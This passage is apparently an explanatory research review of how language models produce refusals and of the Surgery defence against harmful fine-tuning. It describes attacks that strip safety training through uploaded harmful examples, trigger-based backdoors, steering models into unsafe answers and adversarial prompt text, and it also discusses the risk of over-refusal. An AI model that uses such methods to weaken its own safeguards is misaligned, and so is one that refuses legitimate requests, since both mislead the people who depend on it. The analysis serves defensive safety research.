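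For refusal itself, the researchers took the residual stream $h$ at the last position before the answer, applied the model's final output matrix to it, and compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $\mathcal{C}$ typical of compliance:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)} .$$

Here $z_r(h)$ is the score that $h$ gives to token $r$. If refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and compliance tokens 0.2 before an MLP, RES is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.1. If the totals after the MLP are 0.8 and 0.05, RES is 2.8, so the MLP has shifted RES by 1.7 towards refusal. The researchers averaged this shift over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, which removes any shift towards refusal that a layer produces on every prompt.

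In all 18 instruction-tuned models, the MLPs wrote more refusal in total than the attention layers. Post-training increased MLP writing in every pair and attention writing in 12. It also moved the writing towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing before post-training and 64% after. Post-training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to detect, since the base models' outputs already distinguished harmful from harmless prompts.

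Six Qwen models that can reason before answering produced little refusal signal while they reasoned. At the start of the answer, the MLPs' median total contribution to that signal jumped to 16.8. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.9 for the MLPs and −1.5 for attention.

Reading intermediate vectors with the final output matrix may exaggerate the role of the late layers. A middle layer could add a refusal signal that only later layers convert into a higher probability for tokens such as "I". The whole effect would then appear to come from those later layers.

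Replacing parts of the computation is a stronger test. Weng and colleagues matched 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones. While a model processed a harmless prompt, they replaced its attention outputs in selected layers, at the last position before the answer, with those from the matching harmful prompt. In another run, they made the same replacement but reset the MLP outputs of selected layers, mostly later ones, to their original values for the harmless prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless prompts each model refused.

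| Model, without reasoning | Unmodified | Attention outputs replaced | MLP outputs also reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three models, attention outputs from the harmful prompt caused refusals, and resetting the MLPs prevented most of them. A comparison on 50 other pairs tested whether resetting any later component would do the same. Resetting the MLPs removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of the shift in RES in the three models, while resetting attention in the same layers removed 19.2% in Gemma and increased the shift in Llama and Qwen3.

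Which MLPs are reset matters less consistently. In Qwen3-8B, resetting randomly chosen later MLPs removed about 30% of the shift, compared with 65% to 69% for the selected ones, but in Gemma the random set removed almost as much as the selected set. The account also fits Qwen3.5-9B poorly. Resetting its MLPs removed only 11% to 19% of the shift, and the replacement hardly changed its answers. For the other three models, the evidence suggests that attention brings in information about the request and that later MLPs turn much of it into a refusal.

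### Transplanted weights

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) asked which weights hold the tendency to refuse. They copied some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training, then counted refusals by hand. They used prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which each have 28 layers.

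| Weights copied | Refusals of 100 harmful prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers, both kinds | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers, both kinds | 44 | 7 |

In a second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, copying MLP weights also transferred more refusals than copying attention weights. On one set of 30 harmful prompts, copying MLP weights led to 21 refusals and copying attention weights led to 5. The comparison somewhat favours MLPs, because they contain several times as many weights as the attention layers in both pairs. The refusals were also indiscriminate in the first pair, where the hybrid with copied MLP weights refused 33% of the harmless prompts. Zong and colleagues had selected those prompts for the same disagreement between the two models, so that rate doesn't estimate how often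 the hybrid would refuse ordinary requests.

When the researchers copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers, the most effective block in the first pair was layers 8 to 11, counting from zero. It produced 13 refusals of 100 harmful prompts and only one refusal of a harmless prompt. These layers are in the middle of the network, well before the layers where Weng and colleagues observed the strongest writing. Both studies may be right, because weights in the middle could start a process whose effect on the output tokens appears later. But the location also varies between models. On the same set of 30 prompts, the first half of the layers transferred 18 refusals in the Llama pair, and the second half transferred none.

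The blocks also interact. Adding them one at a time in the most effective order raised refusals to 64 with six of the seven blocks, but adding the last block lowered the number to 61. A count for one block therefore doesn't measure its share of the model's refusals.

The hybrid with 61 refusals kept the attention weights of a model without this safety training. Those weights must already have carried enough information about the request to the start of the answer for the new MLPs to use. This agrees with the small change in the number of sink heads that Gu and colleagues found after chat training. The hybrid's refusals would be hard to explain if developers created refusal mainly by retraining the attention to sinks. Harmful fine-tuning could still weaken refusal through attention, because MLPs can't respond to a request that no head passes on.

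### Whether steering needs a change in attention

Adding a vector to push a model towards or away from refusal is called steering. The vector can alter a head's queries and keys, and so its attention weights, or it can alter the values the head passes on. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested which of these changes produces the steering effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

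For every token of the answer, they ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights. They then ran the same step with steering but forced every head in every layer to use the saved weights. In another experiment, they did the same with the value vectors. The table averages the paper's separate results for the three models. A low number in the middle column means that steering towards refusal worked, and a high number in the last column means that steering away from refusal worked.

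| Condition | Harmless requests not refused when steered to refuse | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer when steered to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Normal steering | 1.7% | 82.7% |
| Attention weights frozen | 8.0% | 71.3% |
| Values frozen | 68.3% | 21.3% |
| Steering vector removed from the input to the values | 47.7% | 34.7% |
| Steering vector removed from the input to the MLPs | 48.0% | 38.7% |

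Freezing the attention weights caused an average drop of 8.83 percentage points, and freezing the values caused a drop of 64. The fourth row shows the result of removing only what the steering vector directly adds to the values, while keeping the changes that arrive through earlier layers. That direct contribution accounts for most of the values' effect. The last row shows that steering also acts directly on the MLPs.

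The researchers compared the first kind of vector, a difference of averages, with two kinds they had trained. In Gemma and Llama, the three had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet they acted through largely the same connections between components. This may partly explain why the 11 directions of Joad and colleagues had such similar effects.

Attention weights matter more in ordinary refusals than under steering. Steering adds the same vector to every token, so a head that averages values picks it up almost regardless of which ordinary tokens it attends to. When a user asks for a phishing email, however, the evidence of harm is in particular words, and a head has to attend to those words or to tokens that have already taken in their meaning.

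The sink is an exception even in steering. In the derivation by Cheng and colleagues, the steering vector adds the following to a head's output at token $i$:

$$\alpha \left(\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{\mathrm{RMS}_j}\right) u .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $u$ is a fixed vector for each head, and $\mathrm{RMS}_j$ is the root mean square of the entries of token $j$'s vector, which normalisation divides the vector by. The RMS is very large for a token with massive activations, so the steering vector almost disappears at the sink. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, the RMS is 1 at ordinary tokens and 100 at the sink, and the head gives the sink half its attention. The factor in front of $u$ is then 0.005 + 0.5, or about 0.51. If the sink gets 90% of the attention, the factor falls to 0.009 + 0.1, or about 0.11. Freezing the attention weights keeps the sink's share at its unsteered value, so the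 experiment doesn't test this loss of steering.

### Dilution and writing

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary refusal. Take one head, with output matrix $W_O$, and its row of attention weights for token $i$, the last token before the answer. The head's push towards refusal is the component of its output along the refusal direction:

$$p_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad c_j = (v_j W_O)\cdot \hat r .$$

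The number $c_j$ is what token $j$ would contribute if it received all of the head's attention. Arditi and colleagues measured each head's total push in Qwen 1.8B and examined the eight heads where it was largest. These heads normally attend to the user's instruction, but adversarial text can draw their attention away.

Let $w$ be the weight on the sink and $c_s$ the sink's contribution. Let $\bar c$ be the average contribution of the other tokens, weighted by the attention they receive. Then

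$$p_i = w\,c_s + (1-w)\,\bar c .$$

If the sink's score rises and no other score changes, the softmax scales the other weights down by a common factor. Both $c_s$ and $\bar c$ stay the same, and the push changes by

$$\Delta p_i = -\Delta w\,\bar c + \Delta w\,c_s .$$

The first term is dilution. When a head attends more to the sink, it attends less to the request and passes on less of the request's signal. The second term is writing. The head also adds more of the sink's own value, which pushes the model towards or away from refusal.

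In the request "Write a phishing email", suppose "phishing" has a contribution of 5 in some head and all other ordinary tokens have 0. Before the change, the head gives 50% of its attention to the BOS token, 40% to "phishing" and 2% to each of the other five tokens, so $\bar c$ is 0.4 × 5 / 0.5 = 4. The change raises the BOS token's share to 80% and lowers that of "phishing" to 16%.

| Sink's contribution $c_s$ | Push at $w = 0.5$ | Push at $w = 0.8$ | Change from dilution | Change from writing |
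|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | −1.2 | +0.6 + 1.2 = +1.8 |

The head's attention changes identically in all four rows, but the push towards refusal can fall, stay the same or rise. Dilution can favour refusal if the head normally passes on a signal against refusing, because $\bar c$ is then negative and more attention to the sink weakens that signal. Cheng and colleagues found a head in Gemma 2 2B that appears to remove concepts related to harm while the other heads add them, so different heads could plausibly have opposite effects. If every head attended more to its sink, the model would not necessarily refuse less.

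Short value vectors at the sink limit the effect of writing in any one head, but the total over the network could still be large. If 900 heads each gave the BOS token 80% of their attention and had a $c_s$ of 0.01, together they would add 7.2 along the refusal direction. Most of that would be the same for every request, because the BOS token's value is fixed. If the average weight were 80% for one request and 78% for another, the two sums would differ by only 0.18. Dilution doesn't depend on the sink's value, so it is the more plausible way for an ordinary BOS token to affect refusal. A sink later in the prompt can carry information about the request, so writing could have more effect there.

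### Telling the two routes apart

Measuring each token's contribution along the refusal direction, $c_s$ for the sink and $c_j$ for the others, distinguishes dilution from writing. If $c_s$ is close to zero in a head while the words of the request have large contributions, only dilution can matter there. Because Joad and colleagues found several refusal directions, the measurement should cover more than one of them, or at least a direction derived from a broad mixture of prompts.

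Researchers can then confirm the result by setting the sink's value vector to zero in one head without changing the attention weights. This removes what the sink writes but leaves the dilution. In the second row of the table, it would raise the push at $w = 0.8$ from 0.0 to 0.8, which dilution keeps below the 2.0 that "phishing" supplied before the change. To undo the dilution, researchers would restore the weights on the request's tokens to their earlier values while holding the sink's contribution fixed.

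The position of the measurement in the text also matters. Weng and colleagues found strong refusal writing at the start of the answer, so the important row is the one just before the first answer token. In a text of 201 tokens, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in that row alone would raise Liu and colleagues' sink value by only 0.3/200, or 0.0015. Conversely, a large difference in sink values may come entirely from tokens that the model writes after it has refused or complied.

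### From the head to the answer

In either route, a head's push usually has to pass through later MLPs to have its full effect on the answer, and MLPs don't respond in proportion to their input. Suppose one hidden unit receives the push $p$ from the example and writes $3 \times \max(0,\, p - 1)$ in favour of refusal. Dilution that lowers $p$ from 2.0 to 0.8 lowers the unit's output from 3.0 to zero. If other heads add 4.0 to the unit's input, the same dilution lowers the input from 6.0 to 4.8 and the output from 15.0 to 11.4, a loss of about a quarter. The same shift of attention to the sink can therefore remove a weak refusal signal completely but leave a strong one largely intact.

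A head may also write along a direction that an MLP uses to detect harm but write little along the refusal direction, so the formula for $p_i$ would understate its role. Researchers can check for this by changing the head's attention to the sink and measuring how much the later MLPs write along the refusal direction, as Weng and colleagues did for whole attention layers. If the model refuses less and restoring those MLPs' original outputs brings the refusals back, the change in sink attention acted through them. If the refusals don't return, the effect took another path, which the results for Qwen3.5-9B suggest can happen.

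## Sink values before and after harmful fine-tuning

Surgery, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, is the most direct test so far of a link between attention sinks and safety. Liu and colleagues measured the difference between how much each head attends to the sink on harmful answers and on refusals, then trained models with a penalty on that difference. The penalty lowers the share of harmful answers, though it is less clear whether the sinks are the reason.

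### Harmful fine-tuning

Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, in which they train a model on examples a customer uploads and host the result. If some of the examples answer harmful requests, training makes such answers more probable and the model refuses less. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya et al., 2025) reports that a few harmful examples in the customer's data can break a model's safety training. Some subtler attacks use examples that look harmless but still weaken refusal, and others teach the model to misbehave only when a trigger appears.

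Liu and colleagues study the simplest case, where a share $p$ of the uploaded examples is harmful and the company can't tell which ones. In their standard experiment, the customer uploads 100 harmful request-answer pairs and 900 school-level math word problems from the GSM8K dataset, so $p$ is 0.1. After five passes through this mixture, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of 1,000 malicious test prompts.

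A company can defend a model against harmful fine-tuning by filtering the pre-training data, hardening the model before the customer's data arrives, changing the fine-tuning itself or repairing the model afterwards. Surgery changes the fine-tuning, as does Lisa, an earlier defence and one of the main ones Surgery is compared with. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on harmful prompts with safe answers, and limits how far the weights move in each phase.

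### Sink divergence

Surgery requires two sets of texts. One pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers ($X_m$), and the other pairs harmful prompts with refusals ($X_r$). The model reads these texts but doesn't write them. For each head $h$, the sink divergence is

$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r),$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the sink value, the average attention weight that the head gives to the sink token. A head that averages 0.62 on harmful answers and 0.55 on refusals has a divergence of +0.07.

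Sink divergence doesn't directly measure how a head processes the request, because the causal mask prevents the prompt's tokens from attending to the answer. If a harmful answer and a refusal follow the same prompt and have the same sink token, the prompt tokens' rows of attention weights are identical in both texts. This includes the row for the last token before the answer, where much of the refusal signal appears. Any difference between the two sink values must therefore come from the number of answer tokens and how they attend to the sink.

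Liu and colleagues found about as many heads with a positive divergence as with a negative one, and describe these as two distinct groups. The even split is weak evidence for two groups, because half the divergences would also be positive if they formed a single bell curve centred on zero.

In the Llama model with the Lisa defence, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 of 1,024 (54.0%) with no harmful training data to 580 (56.6%) when half the data was harmful. Lisa's harmful score also rose, from 14.8% when 10% of the data was harmful to 20.1% when 40% was.

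Liu and colleagues say that this joint increase implies a causal connection, but harmful data could cause both changes separately. The harmful training examples and the texts for measuring divergence also come from the same dataset, RepNoise-Refusal. Training on more of these answers makes a model more familiar with the measurement texts, and that familiarity alone might change its sink values. Liu and colleagues could test this with harmful answers from an unrelated source.

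### Switching off heads by sign

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues set the outputs of more and more heads from each group to zero. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the result. According to its introduction, the heading of the relevant passage and the figure's caption, switching off positive heads makes the model less harmful. One sentence in that passage reports the reverse, with more harm after switching off positive heads and less after switching off negative ones, but the next sentence concludes that positive heads contribute to harm. Their lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference also refers to a group of harm-associated heads, but it doesn't mention the experiment.

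The odd sentence is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper contradicts it. However, the off-switch explanation of sinks would suggest the same direction. Under that explanation, heads with positive divergence would be more active on refusals, so switching them off might make the model more harmful.

The two groups have opposite effects on the harmful score. Whichever group raises it, this makes general damage a less likely explanation, because damage alone should move the score in the same direction for both. But the groups may differ in other respects, such as the layers their heads are in, and the paper describes no comparison with random heads from the same layers. Setting a head's output to zero also removes everything the head contributes, so the experiment can show that certain heads matter but not that their attention to the sink does.

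Based on these observations, Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the heads involved in learning harmful patterns during fine-tuning can be distinguished by the sign of their sink divergence. They call this the separable sink divergence hypothesis.

### The penalty

Surgery adds a penalty on positive divergence to the ordinary training objective:

$$\min_w\; f(w) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{ReLU}(d_h).$$

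Here $f(w)$ is the loss on the customer's data for weights $w$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a head with negative divergence adds nothing to the penalty.

For example, if a model has four heads with divergences of 0.10, 0.02, −0.05 and −0.20, the positive ones add up to 0.12. Dividing by the four heads gives 0.03, and multiplying by the standard strength of $\lambda = 300$ gives a penalty of 9. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the first two heads' attention to the sink on harmful answers or by raising it on refusals. The penalty is zero once no head has a positive divergence.

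Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of the customer's examples, a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss on the customer's examples.
3. Compute every head's sink value on the harmful answers and on the refusals, and subtract.
4. Compute the gradient of the penalty, add it to the first gradient and update the weights.

With 1,000 examples, batches of 10 and five passes, this comes to 500 updates. The penalty uses only the refusals' attention weights, so it never directly trains the model to write a refusal. Surgery differs in this way from Lisa, which trains on safe answers.

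After training, more than 96% of heads had a negative divergence. The penalty does not push a head's divergence below zero on the current batch, but divergence varies between batches, and a head with a slightly negative average will still be positive on some of them. Training would keep lowering that head's divergence until this rarely happened.

Liu and colleagues also summed the divergences in each layer. The sums became negative throughout Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B but stayed closer to zero in the early layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the early layers matter more for learning from harmful data. A simpler explanation is that the lowest layers usually have weak sinks. If a head gives the sink only 3% of its attention on harmful answers, that share can fall by at most three percentage points.

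The Surgery paper cites seven other studies of where safety resides in a model to support its interpretation, and calls their results largely consistent. One of them, *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), fits poorly. According to the Surgery paper's summary, it found the early layers most important in Llama-2-7B, but the middle and final layers in Gemma-2-9B and the last layer in Qwen2-7B.

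### Harmful scores under attack

The table gives harmful scores, as percentages, after fine-tuning on the standard mixture. The test prompts in the first three columns come from BeaverTails. HarmBench and SorryBench are other collections of harmful requests.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | Llama-3-8B, SorryBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 28.75 | 30.91 |
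| Lisa | 14.8 | 32.2 | 17.2 | 20.75 | 22.73 |
| SafeGrad | 18.5 | 9.5 | 17.3 | 23.50 | 23.64 |
| AsFT | 16.1 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 22.50 | 22.50 |
| Surgery | 8.9 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 9.50 | 12.95 |

SafeGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with the safety objective. AsFT penalises weight changes that depart from the direction of the original safety training. Surgery has the lowest score in every column, even when three defences omitted from the table are included.

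Surgery did not make the Llama model worse at mathematics. With Surgery, it answered 68.5% of the GSM8K test questions correctly, compared with 64.7% without a defence and 69.5% with Lisa. On Gemma, Surgery's harmful score was 1.3 percentage points lower than SafeGrad's, but its accuracy was also lower, at 77.1% compared with 80.4%.

The defence also remained effective when Liu and colleagues changed the attack. The harmful score stayed between 8.8% and 9.6% as the harmful share of the data went from 5% to 20%, and between 8.3% and 9.7% as the number of training examples went from 500 to 2,500. When the customer's task was classifying film reviews or news articles instead of mathematics, the scores were 9.4% and 7.4% respectively. Surgery needed only a little more time and GPU memory than undefended training (0.24 hours and 102 GB, compared with 0.19 hours and 97 GB), while Lisa needed 0.42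 hours and 148 GB.

Surgery's advantage over other defences may come partly from the data. Its penalty uses harmful answers from RepNoise-Refusal, which also supplies the attack data and extends BeaverTails, the source of the main test prompts. A real company wouldn't know in advance what kind of harmful material a customer would upload. The protection also extends to HarmBench and SorryBench prompts, but the attack in those tests still used RepNoise-Refusal.

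The result without harmful data is harder to explain with the hypothesis. When the customer uploaded only mathematics problems, Surgery's harmful score was 5.5%, and the lowest score among the other defences was Lisa's 11.3%. Surgery can't have achieved this by keeping the model from learning harmful examples, because the upload contained none. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusal, and Surgery may counteract that. It may also make the model more cautious than it originally was.

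The number of positive heads also doesn't predict how harmful a model is. With Lisa, the harmful score rose from 11.3% without harmful data to 20.1% at a harmful share of 0.4, yet even at a share of 0.5 the model had only 27 more positive heads than at the start. If each positive head accounted for an equal part of that rise, removing 500 of them would lower the score by well over 100 percentage points. Surgery left only 30 positive heads in Llama, more than 500 fewer than with Lisa, but the harmful score was only 5.9 points lower. The count could still be a by-product of some other change that does affect harmfulness.

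### Learning rates and penalty strengths

Surgery's results depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The table gives Llama-3-8B's harmful score followed by its accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent.

| Learning rate | No defence | AsFT | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 14.8 / 47.7 | 15.3 / 27.5 | 1.5 / 19.4 |
| 0.000005 (standard) | 27.6 / 64.7 | 16.1 / 68.2 | 8.9 / 68.5 |
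| 0.00005 | 43.2 / 8.7 | 19.3 / 71.7 | 23.3 / 6.2 |

At the lowest learning rate, Surgery almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems as the undefended model. Another defence, SPARD, kept accuracy at 67.4% at that rate, with a harmful score of 12.3%. At the highest learning rate, Surgery's harmful score rose to 23.3% and its accuracy collapsed, while AsFT had a lower harmful score and higher accuracy. Huang and colleagues had already found that a large learning rate or many passes through the data can make existing defences fail, and Surgery is also vulnerable to a large learning rate.

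*Safety Anchor* argues that such defences fail because large models are redundant, so when a defence restricts their internal workings, fine-tuning can find another way to the same harmful behaviour. In Surgery's case, this would mean that the heads keep a negative divergence while other parts of the model learn to comply. Liu and colleagues don't report the divergences at the highest learning rate, where the harmful score was 23.3%. If the divergences were still negative at that rate, their sign would not be enough to keep a model safe.

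They also varied the strength of the penalty at the standard learning rate.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Harmful score, Llama-3-8B | Harmful score, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| 300 | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| 500 | 8.4% | 22.2% |

The steep fall between penalty strengths of 0.1 and 10 is good evidence that the penalty causes the improvement, since nothing else in the procedure changes. Between 300 and 500, Qwen's score nearly doubles and its accuracy drops from 90.8% to 86.7%, perhaps because such a strong penalty damages the model. A company would have to find a suitable strength for each model, because the right one for Llama can be too high for Qwen.

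### A penalty on activation size

To find out whether sinks are special, one needs a similar penalty that doesn't involve them. Liu and colleagues ran such a control in an appendix. They replaced sink divergence with "harmful divergence", which compares the lengths of a head's activation vectors:

$$k_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\|c_h(x_i')\| - \|c_h(x_i'')\|\big).$$

Here $x_i'$ is a harmful prompt with a harmful answer, $x_i''$ is a harmful prompt with a refusal, $c_h$ is the activation of head $h$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The penalty keeps heads from having longer activations on harmful answers than on refusals. The rest of the training procedure is the same.

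Liu and colleagues present this as the strength of a head's "harmful vector", the average difference between its activations on harmful answers and on refusals, but the formula measures the difference between the activations' lengths. If the activation is (3, 0) on a harmful answer and (0, 3) on a refusal, the difference between the vectors has a length of about 4.2, while the difference between their lengths is zero. The control therefore does not account for direction, which defines the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues.

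| Training | Harmful score, Llama | Accuracy, Llama | Harmful score, Gemma | Accuracy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.6% | 64.7% | 27.3% | 77.0% |
| Activation penalty, best strength | 9.4% | 69.3% | 11.6% | 81.0% |
| Surgery | 8.9% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 77.1% |

The control achieves 97% of Surgery's reduction in the harmful score on Llama and 82% on Gemma. On Llama, the remaining gap is five answers out of 1,000, and changing Surgery's $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 moves its score by the same amount. On Gemma, the gap is 34 answers, too many to attribute to chance in the choice of test prompts. However, the paper gives only one result for each setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The control's accuracy on Gemma is also 3.9 points higher than Surgery's. Changing the strength of Surgery's penalty trades harmfulness against accuracy, so part of the gap may come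 from the two methods being at different points on that trade-off.

Surgery's one practical advantage here is that it works at moderate strengths. The control needed a $\lambda$ of 1,200 for its best result on Gemma, and at a $\lambda$ of 50 it made that model more harmful than no defence did, with a score of 33.6%.

Liu and colleagues attribute Surgery's better results to its penalty changing the heads more thoroughly than the control's penalty does. After Surgery, 30 heads in Llama and 26 in Gemma were still in the positive group, compared with 166 and 85 after the control. Llama's scores don't support this explanation well, since the control left more than five times as many positive heads as Surgery but its score was only half a percentage point higher.

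The two measures also differ in which heads they mark as harmful. Like sink divergence, harmful divergence splits the model's 1,024 heads roughly in half, but 508 heads fall into different groups under the two measures, close to the 512 expected from two unrelated even splits. A head's sign under one measure is therefore almost no help in predicting its sign under the other. If suppressing either set of heads works about equally well in Llama, the sign of the sink divergence is unlikely to identify the particular heads that learn harmful behaviour.

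### Idle heads and opposite penalties

Liu and colleagues looked at the 15th layer after Surgery and found that every head attended more to the sink on refusals than on harmful answers. They interpret this to mean that the heads are more likely to keep information related to refusal, which assumes that the sink carries or preserves information. If a high sink value instead means that a head is idle, as Guo and colleagues found in their experiments on dormant heads, then Surgery makes the heads more active on harmful answers than on refusals.

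The off-switch explanation also has an implication for the control. Suppose the sink's value vector is zero and the other tokens' average value vector has length 10. If a head gives the sink a share $w$ of its attention, its output has length $10(1-w)$.

| Head | Attention to sink: harmful answer / refusal | Output length: harmful answer / refusal | Sink divergence | Harmful divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
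| First | 0.8 / 0.6 | 2 / 4 | +0.2 | −2 |
| Second | 0.6 / 0.8 | 4 / 2 | −0.2 | +2 |

Surgery penalises the first head but not the second, so it would make every head like the second. The control does the opposite. Yet both penalties make Llama much less harmful.

If real heads followed this scheme closely, almost all of them would have opposite signs under the two measures, but only about half do. The length of a head's output also depends on which ordinary tokens it attends to and how long their values are. It therefore remains unclear how much more active Surgery makes the heads. Measuring the lengths of their outputs on harmful answers before and after training would settle this.

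Greater activity could plausibly help by reducing dilution in heads that carry a signal to refuse. The penalty acts on attention within the answer, but a head uses the same weights at every position, so the effect could also appear at the start of the answer. A model that has begun to comply might also be more likely to stop. But this account doesn't explain why a penalty on activation size, which should favour less activity, works nearly as well.

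The two penalties have more in common than a concern with harm. Both use the same labelled texts to make heads respond differently to harmful answers and to refusals. That contrast might preserve the model's ability to tell them apart while it learns from the customer's data, whichever property of the heads the penalty acts on. A simple test would be to reverse Surgery's penalty, so that it punishes negative divergence:

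$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{ReLU}(-d_h).$$

If the reversed penalty made the model more harmful, the direction of the sinks would matter, as the hypothesis requires. If it also reduced harm, the contrast between the two kinds of text would be the better explanation. A penalty on an arbitrary quantity, such as attention to the tenth token, would test whether the sink matters at all.

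Other studies suggest that models recover from harmful fine-tuning fairly easily. Wang and colleagues found that adding random changes to a fine-tuned model's weights can make it less harmful but also lowers its accuracy on the customer's task. Random disturbance can't fully explain Surgery's result at the standard settings, where accuracy stays high, but it may explain part of the result at the lowest learning rate. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a single safety example fully restored safety in five models without making them less useful, regardless of how many harmful examples they had learned from. Surgery uses a batch of refusals at each of its 500 steps, though only indirectly. If one refusal can restore safety, even this indirect influence might be enough.

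### Differences in length and wording

Sink values are averages over whole texts, so a difference in length can produce a divergence by itself. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention at every position up to the 20th and 0.6 at every later one, whatever the text is about. On a refusal of 20 tokens, its sink value is 0.9. On a harmful answer of 200 tokens, it is

$$\frac{19 \times 0.9 + 180 \times 0.6}{199} \approx 0.63 .$$

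The divergence is about −0.27, even though the head behaves the same way on both texts. If the same 20-token prompt comes before each answer, the average sink values are about 0.75 and 0.63, and the divergence shrinks to −0.12.

A head with the opposite pattern, whose attention to the sink is 0.6 up to the 20th position and 0.9 afterwards, would have a divergence of +0.27 on the two texts without a prompt. Text length could therefore produce both positive and negative divergences, and the sign would indicate only whether a head's attention to the sink rises or falls along a text.

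The paper doesn't give the lengths of its harmful answers and refusals or mention trimming them to equal length. Its example outputs suggest how large the difference can be. When asked how to tie someone's shoelaces together unnoticed, the undefended model wrote more than 120 words of advice, while the model trained with Surgery declined in 14 words.

Differences in length can't easily explain why the count of positive heads rose from 553 to 580 in the models with Lisa. If Liu and colleagues used the same texts for every model, the lengths didn't change, so something in the models must have. But the lengths still affect which heads are positive and which are negative, and the hypothesis depends on the sign. Some heads might change sign if the refusals were as long as the harmful answers.

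Wording is also a problem, because refusals repeat a few stock phrases and some heads respond to small details of spelling. The head in Gemma 7B that attends to apostrophes would attend away from the sink more often on a refusal full of "I can't" and "I'm sorry", which would give it a positive divergence for a reason unrelated to harm.

Researchers could control for length by comparing only the first 20 tokens of each answer. To control for wording, they could add a third set of texts containing ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests. If a head attends to the sink as much on these answers as on harmful ones, its attention to the sink depends on whether the text is an answer or a refusal rather than on whether it is harmful. Surgery's penalty would then separate refusing from answering in general, which could make a model refuse harmless requests too.

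### Over-refusal

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models refuse legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. They measured harmful scores, accuracy on the customer's task and use of computing resources, none of which would reveal such refusals. The accuracy figures show that the Llama model still answers mathematics problems and classifies texts at the standard settings, but the customer's data consisted of such tasks, so these are the requests it is least likely to refuse.

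The shoelace question describes a prank, and the classifier labelled the other models' answers as non-violent unethical behaviour. The model trained with Surgery said it could not give instructions for doing this without the person's consent. Some people would find that refusal appropriate and others excessive, but it counts as a success in the harmful score either way, which gives some cause for concern. In the paper's other example, the model declined to explain how to crack a game, calling it illegal or harmful. Both examples are true refusals, so Surgery evidently does more than make answers vague or incoherent. The paper doesn't report how often the model refuses overall.

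At the lowest learning rate, the model had a harmful score of 1.5% and an accuracy of 19.4% on mathematics. It could have produced these figures by refusing many of the problems or by trying to solve them and failing. Counting how many of the wrong answers were refusals would distinguish the two.

### Replication

No independent replication of Surgery seems to have appeared so far. Su and colleagues describe the penalty in their survey as a way to use sinks, but they don't test it. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) invited people to reproduce papers from the conference with coding agents, claim by claim, between 15 July and 2 August 2026. Its overview page lists no reproduction of Surgery.

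Liu and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and they list the lack of larger and proprietary models as a limitation. They have released their code, which should need only small changes to reverse the penalty or trim the texts to equal length.

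## Sinks inside the prompt and the loss of refusal

Harmful fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Someone who can only write prompts may instead add adversarial text to a harmful request to make the model comply. This text cannot change the key or value of an opening BOS token, but some of its tokens can become sinks. Heads that would otherwise attend to the request might then attend to those tokens.

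### Attention leaves the request

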